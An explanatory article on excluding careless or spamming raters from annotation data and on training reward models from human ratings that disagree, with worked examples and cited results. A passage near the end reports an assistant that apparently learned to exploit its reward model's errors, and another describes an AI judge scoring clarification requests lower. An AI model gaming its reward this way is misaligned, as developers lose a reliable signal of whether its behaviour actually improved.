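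They first measured accuracy, the share of all raters that a method correctly classifies as spammers or non-spammers. Removing nobody scores 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey, because most raters are not spammers. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing anyone else subtracts one, so a method beats removing nobody only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. No method achieved this on the survey. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa achieved it when they removed fewer than about 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

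The answers also became less varied. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. CrowdTruth reduced entropy faster than MACE and kappa did. A fall in entropy could be good if the lost answers were random clicks, so the researchers also compared the remaining raters' average on each item with the average of everyone not marked as a spammer. On the survey, the three methods barely changed the gap between the two averages until they had removed about 5% of raters, after which it grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods. Every method eventually moved the average away from that of the non-spammers, and Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters.

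A project that followed the advice would keep at least 13 of the 19 raters marked as spammers in DICES-350 and at least 30 of the 40 in the survey, because the 5% is not an estimate of how many raters are bad. The advice applies to methods that look only at people's answers, so finding the remaining spammers requires other evidence.

### How real spammers answered

Most of the raters marked as spammers looked like everyone else in their MACE and CrowdTruth scores and in how much their answers varied. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer to everything, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters. Among the DICES-350 ratings that the dataset's makers kept, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rater who used the three answers in those proportions would have an entropy of about 1.2 bits, compared with about 1.6 for someone clicking at random and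 0 for someone who always answered "safe".

Methods based on agreement work best against spammers who click at random. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated such spammers, MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa all detected them well. When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa did no better than removing nobody. MACE found all of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, for the reason given earlier.

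Kappa's failure is surprising because a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary, which should rank them below most honest raters. But kappa is undefined when two raters both give the same single answer every time, so the result may depend on how the software treated those pairs.

Annotators in other projects have given fixed answers too. In *PhyGround* (2026), 459 people scored AI-generated videos for physical realism, and constant or nearly constant scores were the most common reason for removing someone. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes several prolific Mechanical Turk workers who labelled Reddit posts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed strategy.

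The evidence that spammers give fixed answers is partly circular. The makers of DICES-350 looked for people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, so their list of spammers was bound to include people with fixed answers. *PhyGround* also searched for constant scores. The survey's spammer labels depend less on the ratings, because two of the researchers assigned them by checking written answers for text that several people had submitted, copies of the question and incoherent replies. But someone could paste nonsense into a text box and still answer the rating questions sincerely, which may explain why some of the people labelled as spammers gave ratings similar to everyone else's.

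Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only these two, mostly because the other datasets' creators had never identified spammers or no longer had the spammers' data. Five percent of raters is only six people in one dataset and ten in the other. Their "honest average" also includes any cheats whom the original checks missed. The threshold could easily differ for a project that rates an assistant's replies, so 5% is better used as a warning level than as a quota.

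### When most removals are mistakes

A filter can catch most dishonest raters and keep most honest ones, yet still remove more honest raters than dishonest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters act in bad faith, and a filter removes 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 honest raters. Then 90 of its 150 removals, or 60%, are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters acted in bad faith, the same error rates would make 89% of removals wrong.

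The harm also depends on which honest raters the filter flags. Suppose 180 of the 900 honest raters share a minority view, and 72 of the 90 who are flagged come from that group. This could happen with a filter based on agreement. Removing everyone flagged leaves 108 minority raters among 810 honest ones, so the minority's share falls from 20% to 13.3%.

The next table covers one reply in this example. Honest raters in the majority give it a 4, honest raters in the minority give it a 2, and bad-faith raters give it 3 on average. The second check in the table uses something unrelated to opinion, such as reading time. It also flags 60% of bad-faith raters and 10% of honest ones, independently of the first filter.

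| Rule | Bad-faith share of ratings | Minority share of honest ratings | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 10.0% | 20.0% | 3.54 |
| Remove everyone the filter flags | 4.7% | 13.3% | 3.70 |
| Remove only people whom both checks flag | 6.7% | 19.4% | 3.57 |
| Give flagged raters a weight of 0.6 | 8.1% | 17.5% | 3.60 |
| Keep only honest raters (the ideal) | 0% | 20.0% | 3.60 |

If the project removes everyone the filter flags, the share of bad-faith ratings falls by more than half, but the average ends up further from the ideal than if the project had kept everyone. If it removes only people flagged by both checks, it removes 45 people, nine of them honest. That means 20% of removals are wrong instead of 60%, but 64 of the 100 bad-faith raters stay.

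The weight of 0.6 is the probability that a flagged rater is honest. It gives almost exactly the right average here, but partly by luck, because the remaining bad-faith scores lower the average about as much as reducing the minority's weight raises it.

### Evidence, review and a chance to explain

A second check is useful only if it relies on a different kind of evidence. Kappa and CrowdTruth scores both measure agreement, so a rater with unusual tastes can fail both for the same reason. *PhyGround* combined four signals: constant scores, identical scores on every question about a video, distance from other raters, and behaviour on the page. Honest people can be strict or lenient, so a rater who differed from the others by more than 1.8 points on average, on a five-point scale, could be removed only if there was other evidence, such as very short visits or videos the rater had never played.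 A short visit was not enough by itself either, because careful people can work fast, and the counter that recorded plays sometimes failed.

These rules still removed 107 raters (23.3%), far above the 5% that Fleisig and colleagues advise when excluding raters based on their answers alone. *PhyGround* also found that raters spent the longest on the videos they disagreed about most, which is some evidence that rushing was not the main cause of their disagreement.

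A project can also decide whom to exclude without measuring how well raters agree with each other. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of personal judgements of how attractive images are, removed 16 of 145 raters. The researchers looked for people who were unusually bad at repeating their own scores, gave nearly the same score to everything or answered too fast. None of these tests penalises someone for liking images that others dislike.

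*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) was much stricter with another subjective task. It removed raters who failed easy test items, gave the same response to more than 80% of tasks or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. These rules cut the data from 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. The researchers then discarded whole questionnaires with agreement scores of 0.4 or below, and average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550. As with HelpSteer2, higher agreement does not show that the filter removed the right people.

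After the automatic checks, someone should read the flagged raters' work. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes this process for a study in which people judged whether AI-generated images were harmful. The software flagged people for failing attention checks, finishing in under 20 minutes, leaving fewer than two comments, contradicting themselves or choosing "not harmful" for more than 35 of about 55 images. Reviewers then decided whether to keep each person's data. They could excuse a failed check if the rater had answered "unsure" or explained the choice, and they could keep a flagged rater who had written thoughtful comments. A nonsensical reason for calling an image harmful counted strongly against the rater.

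Human review matters most for the flag on "not harmful" answers. Many honest raters with a high tolerance for offensive images would trigger it, and removing them automatically would make the remaining raters look more easily offended than everyone the study recruited, taken as a group.

Balayn and Bozzon found limits to automatic scores when they applied CrowdTruth to the toxicity ratings described earlier. They judged by hand 60 raters who had very high or very low CrowdTruth scores. Their judgements matched the scores closely when they reduced the ratings to toxic or non-toxic (a mean squared error of 0.01) but poorly on the original five-point scale (0.31). Even with two options, CrowdTruth could find spammers but could not distinguish occasional mistakes from valid minority judgements. Balayn and Bozzon conclude that someone has to choose the cut-off by examining the data.

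Reviewers have preferences too, and one who likes long replies may think a rater careless for giving a long reply a low score. The helpfulness project can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the rater's working times, test results and written reasons before the disputed scores.

The rater should also have a chance to respond. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 22.4% of respondents said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. A rejection lowers a worker's approval rate, which can disqualify them from later jobs. Huang and colleagues recommend explaining rejections and advise against rejecting work for its timing unless the speed is humanly impossible. They found that minimum task times do little good, since 41.5% of workers said they respond by doing other things until enough time has passed.

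Explaining a decision can conflict with keeping detection methods secret. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects described earlier do not tell contractors what raised suspicion. Reviewers on the helpfulness project could instead ask about particular ratings without naming the check that flagged them: "You gave this reply a 1. What was wrong with it?" A rater who spotted an error that everyone else missed can then point to it. If doubts remain, the project can leave the ratings out of its data and still pay for the work, since refusing someone's pay should require stronger evidence than discounting a score.

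### Smaller steps than removing a person

If only some of a rater's work looks careless, the project can drop those ratings and keep the rest. *XPASS-Vis* discarded 3,254 individual responses that were too fast, whether or not the rater had passed the other checks. This works for a rater who hurried through the last ten replies of a shift, but not for one who had a chatbot do the work, because the chatbot may also have produced the ratings that look normal.

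Giving an annotator's labels a lower weight makes sense when the evidence about that annotator is mixed, as long as the weight does not depend only on agreement. The project should recalculate the weights as new evidence arrives.

### Checking and publishing the exclusions

Before removing anyone, the project should compare the people it plans to exclude with those it plans to keep. The published totals for DICES-350 show that its makers excluded 14 of 61 men, 5 of 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters. Chance could explain much of this, because only 19 people were excluded and raters can be grouped in several ways. But if men and women judge safety differently, the exclusions shifted the results, even if each one was justified.

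Such comparisons depend on what raters say about themselves. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 52% of workers said questions about age cause them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. The project should therefore also compare opinions directly, for instance by checking whether excluded raters preferred shorter replies than the others did.

A project should publish its results with and without the excluded raters, so that readers can see whether, for example, assistant A beats assistant B only after the exclusions. It should also publish its exclusion rules, the number of people each rule removed and, where privacy allows, the excluded ratings. Fleisig and colleagues could run their experiment because the DICES-350 release includes the ratings of people its makers had flagged.

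Published studies often lack the details needed to judge their data. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about 2,667 labelling tasks from research papers on language processing. The papers gave the number of items for 86% of tasks but described raters' training for only 19% and released the guidelines for only 34%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report quality control for every task.

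### When to filter more strictly

A stricter filter is easier to justify on objective questions. A rater who keeps marking Sydney as the capital of Australia makes the data worse, however sincere they are. Removing accurate raters by mistake still wastes money and treats them unfairly, but it doesn't remove a valid opinion from the data. If other evidence shows that a rater read the replies, the project can stop using their answers to factual questions and keep their usefulness scores.

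In *Brexit Means Brexit*, eight people labelled each Reddit post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Agreement scores for the first two large batches were 0.746 and 0.710, below the 0.80 the researchers expected. They had required workers to have an approval rate of at least 98%, but this did not keep out people who labelled without reading, partly because many requesters avoid rejecting work for fear of bad reviews. The researchers therefore measured how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven. After they removed the low-scoring workers and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

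Using agreement was reasonable here because judging the stance of a post depends less on taste than judging the helpfulness of a reply, and because the researchers had already found signs of careless work by reading the labels. The measure could still have missed workers who always chose "neither", the most common answer.

A coordinated attack also calls for stricter and faster action, because attackers push scores in a chosen direction. Suppose 12 honest raters give a reply an average of 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. Adding three random clickers leaves the expected average at 3, while adding three attackers who give it a 5 raises the average to 3.4. If dozens of accounts start promoting the same product, the project should suspend them and set their ratings aside before it reviews each case.

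A shared opinion among accounts is weak evidence of an attack, since a link on a forum can bring in many real people with similar tastes. Shared payment details, identical written reasons or the same rare mistakes on test questions are better evidence. If reviewers clear an account, the project should restore its ratings.

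## Training a model on ratings that still disagree

After the exclusions, the helpfulness project still has conflicting ratings that it must turn into training targets. A standard reward model gives each reply a single number. If a share p of raters chooses reply A over reply B, the best-fitting gap between their numbers is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.85 when p is 70% and 0 when raters split evenly. A sharply divided group can therefore produce the same gap as a group that mildly prefers A. In practice, Fang and colleagues found that models trained on the share of raters behind each reply learned smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels.

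### What a 65% preference can mean

Suppose raters choose the longer of two replies 65% of the time. They may all lean slightly towards longer replies. But the same figure appears if honest raters split 70 to 30 and a quarter of all raters click at random:

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65

At least two other explanations also give 65%.

| Explanation | Two raters agree on a pair | One rater repeats a choice | Individual raters over many pairs |
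|---|---|---|---|
| All raters lean slightly towards longer replies | 54.5% | 54.5% | Everyone chooses the longer reply about 65% of the time |
| Honest raters split 70 to 30, and 25% of all raters click at random | 54.5% | 87.5% | 52.5% always choose it, 22.5% never do, 25% do about half the time |
| Honest raters all prefer the longer reply, and 70% of all raters click at random | 54.5% | 65% | 30% always choose it, 70% do about half the time |
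| Everyone agrees on every pair, but the longer reply is better in only 65% of pairs | 100% | 100% | Everyone chooses it about 65% of the time |

With one rating per pair and no rater identifiers, the project can measure only the 65%. A second rating from a different person would show whether raters agree on each pair, but it would not distinguish a mild shared preference from a real split diluted by random clicks. To distinguish them, the project needs repeat ratings from the same person, or identifiers that link each person's choices across pairs.

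*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two replies cannot reveal the hidden mix of rater types, and that the project would need rankings of three or more. A ranking links several choices by the same person, as an identifier does. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) did recover the preferences of two types of rater from anonymous comparisons, but this was in a toy problem. The researchers' model already included the right number of types and the right rule for how each type chooses, information that a real project would not have.

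### From the reward model to the assistant

When raters differ in ways that a reward model's input doesn't record, the model's scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each reply's average chance of beating the other replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for data in which every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B scores higher because it wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. If C were not in the data, A would score higher.

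Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The reward model learns to score replies higher when they leave the grant out, although reading about it would bother the majority only slightly and the information matters a great deal to the rest. They prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the average benefit of each reply. Scores can recover it if raters use the scale in the same way.

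A reward model that reproduces the raters' vote exactly can still produce an assistant that ignores the minority. Developers usually train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. If τ is the strength of the penalty and gap is the difference in reward between two replies, optimal training multiplies the starting odds of one reply over the other by exp(gap / τ). Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give a long or a short reply, and 70% of raters prefer the long one. With τ at 1, the trained assistant gives the long reply 70% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it does so 99.98% of the time. Lowering the preference to 65% only reduces that to 99.8%.

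### Six training targets

| Method | Training target | Random clicking | Honest minority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The answer most raters gave | The majority outvotes it if it is rare | Disappear from most items |
| Dropping divided items | The agreed answer, on the items that remain | Causes the project to drop clear items | Disappear from nearly all items |
| Label proportions | The share of raters who gave each answer | Pulls the shares closer together | Stay, unless earlier checks removed those raters |
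| A reliability value per rater | Each answer, with less influence for unreliable raters | The model can correct for it | Lose influence if the same people always dissent |
| A predicted distribution of scores | The probability of each score | Looks like wider disagreement | Stay, and can form their own peak |
| Separate models | The answers of one group or person | Can ruin the model for a small group | Stay, if the project knows who holds them |

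Dropping divided items exaggerates agreement more than a majority vote does. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer the longer reply in every pair, and three raters label each pair. Majority labels then favour the longer reply on 78% of pairs. Keeping only unanimous pairs raises the figure to 93%, because all three raters are far more likely to choose the longer reply (34.3%) than the shorter one (2.7%). The remaining data still cover the disputed question but make it look almost settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline with three raters per pair that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

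This method also magnifies the effect of careless work. If a quarter of raters click at random, three raters will fail to agree on about a third of the pairs on which every honest rater agrees, and the project will discard those pairs.

Training on label proportions avoids both problems, but the model still learns any errors from the earlier checks. If 30% of raters like short replies and an agreement filter removes half of them, a 70–30 split becomes 82–18, and the model learns the skewed split. Training on every individual rating has the same effect as training on proportions, as long as each pair has the same number of ratings.

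Estimating each rater's reliability can undo the dilution. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) assumes that a rater draws an answer from the item's true distribution of views with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a noise distribution. The model can estimate ε for each rater because raters label many items and each item has several raters. On seven-category emotion labels, this correction lowered a conservative estimate of unavoidable classification error from 25.8% to 19.7%. With other estimators, the correction could raise the figure.

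Like the model of phone-video ratings, Inoshita's model allows for a range of views on each item, but it can wrongly treat people who consistently hold a rarer view as if they were clicking at random.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of reward models instead of one, so that when 70% of raters prefer reply A, about 70% of the models score it higher. The method needs no identifiers or predefined groups, but without them it can't remove the dilution. With the 65% data, the shorter reply would score higher in 35% of the models instead of 30%.

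Training a separate model for each known group can avoid blending the groups' views, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this suits disagreements caused by real differences in values, not by raters interpreting the question differently.

### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models are less decisive when people disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once on aggregated labels and once on every individual rating. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the reply it scored higher.

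| Test pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, all ratings | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Raters disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite replies | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

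On MultiPref, the model trained on aggregated labels made equally confident predictions for divided and agreed pairs, and slightly more confident ones when raters had strong opposing preferences. Training on all ratings lowered confidence for both kinds of pair, but still did not separate them. A probability of 66% may be about right for a divided pair, but it is too low for one on which nobody opposed the majority. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for divided pairs, as expected. The test sets were small, with 127 agreed and 178 divided pairs for MultiPref.

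Models that predicted a spread as well as an average, described earlier, were better at finding divided pairs. On MultiPref this did not reduce accuracy. The model picked the raters' preferred reply 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the standard model. On HelpSteer2, the model that was best at finding divided pairs was somewhat less accurate (65.9% against 68.3%).

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that the predicted distributions more often had several peaks when human raters disagreed more. This is desirable in such a model, though a second peak could come from careless raters as well as honest ones.

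### Mixing ratings made under different instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from Anthropic in which raters differed for a known reason. Some followed an instruction to choose the more helpful of two replies, and others an instruction to choose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, leaving out which instruction the raters had followed. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply.

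| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful reply to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

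Predicting a distribution alone made the model favour the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. Ranking replies by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores made the model safer, because it penalises any reply that would score very badly under one of the two instructions.

That rule is reasonable for jailbreaks but risky for the helpfulness project. If more than 5% of raters click at random on a five-point scale, over 1% of the scores for every reply will be accidental 1s. A model that predicted those scores perfectly would put the 1st percentile of every reply at 1, so the rule could no longer rank the replies. Even with honest raters, the rule lets the few people who dislike a reply most veto it. The experiment tested only reward models, so it does not show how an assistant trained with them would behave.

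### Does keeping disagreement improve the trained assistant?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. People in the United States and Germany rated the toxicity of replies to prompts about gender, with about three raters per reply. The researchers prepared the ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. They trained the models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

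| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | Up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | Up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also provided three times as much training data, and unanimous replies could have done poorly because there were so few of them. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Since averaging discards the disagreement, the results are better evidence against majority voting on a five-point scale than for preserving disagreement.

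A model that faithfully reflected tolerant raters might be more toxic, so lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a better match with what people think. "Every rating" also includes only the ratings that passed quality control. The researchers had already removed about 25% of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or showing suspicious patterns, such as giving the same score on all five questions about a reply.

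Fang and colleagues compared label proportions with majority labels on four datasets. When they trained one of their base models on MultiPref, majority labels did better on the benchmark RewardBench (75.9% accuracy against 71.7%) but worse on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, proportions did slightly better on both benchmarks. The difference was clearer in the accuracy of the models' probabilities. On PPE-P, the mean squared error of the MultiPref model's probabilities was 0.295 with majority labels and 0.236 with proportions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

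Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small assistant. With the reward model trained on majority labels, the assistant soon got worse, apparently because it had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. It held up better with the reward model trained on proportions. Their own method, which also predicts a spread, did best, but some of its advantage may come from the extra labels it used from other reward models or AI judges.

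Results from labelling harmful text are less encouraging. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a model that predicted each rater's label separately and averaged the predictions did worst of three models on hate-speech posts that divided raters. However, its average confidence on some errors was lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.71 for the most confident model. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested label proportions and models of individual raters on sexist comments in several Arabic dialects, and found a clear effect mainly for Egyptian Arabic.

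Results also depend on who or what judges the trained assistant. Ali and colleagues used an AI model to score toxicity, and Fang and colleagues used another reward model to score replies. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When a request was ambiguous, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings, but 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. A project that uses an AI judge could therefore penalise a sensible response to disagreement, such as asking for clarification.

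### When a single answer is enough

Many products need a single behaviour. For example, an assistant cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it. A company with a settled policy on refusals should train its model to follow that policy even if 40% of raters dislike it. Separate models also cost more to train, and they are useful only if there is a way to determine which one a user wants.

Random errors are less harmful when the company only needs to know which reply most people prefer, because random clicks shrink a 70–30 preference but never reverse it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a standard reward model ranks replies by their average benefit if the variation between raters follows the same pattern for every reply, so simple aggregation is enough in that case.

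Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias caused by systematic shortcuts. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer the shorter reply, but a quarter of all raters pick the longer one without reading. The longer reply then wins 55% of comparisons.

The helpfulness project can use a different training target for each kind of question. It can train on checked answers for factual questions and on its written policy for refusals. For usefulness, it can predict the distribution of scores and test those predictions on the 400 replies that 15 people rated, leaving those replies out of training. If the predicted spreads do not match the real ones, the project should not use the predictions to judge individual replies.

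### What to store

A project can calculate a majority label from individual ratings but cannot recover the ratings from the label. To be able to change its method later, it should store the following for every rating:

- a pseudonymous rater identifier, and any background information the rater agreed to share
- the raw answer, including ties and "cannot say"
- the exact prompt and replies, the order in which the rater saw them, and the version of the instructions
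- the time of the rating, and whether it was a repeat
- the result of each quality check, any weight the project applied, and the rule behind any exclusion

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason to keep rater identifiers. In its model, training on anonymous comparisons can lead to at most one outcome, however the project chooses its questions. If the project can weight each person's labels separately, it can reach any weighted average of the raters' preferences. For example, a company training an assistant for schools could give beginners half the influence even if they make up only 10% of its raters.

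Recording which instructions applied to each comparison also helps. Anthropic's dataset included this information, so Siththaranjan and colleagues could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Repeated human labels remain useful for predicting where people will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), small models trained on such labels beat much larger language models on most test sets, though not on a random sample from HelpSteer2.

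Excluded ratings also belong in the archive, with a flag that keeps them out of training. If the project later learns that its agreement filter mostly removed people who like short replies, it can restore their ratings and retrain the model instead of having to find those people again and pay them to repeat the work.
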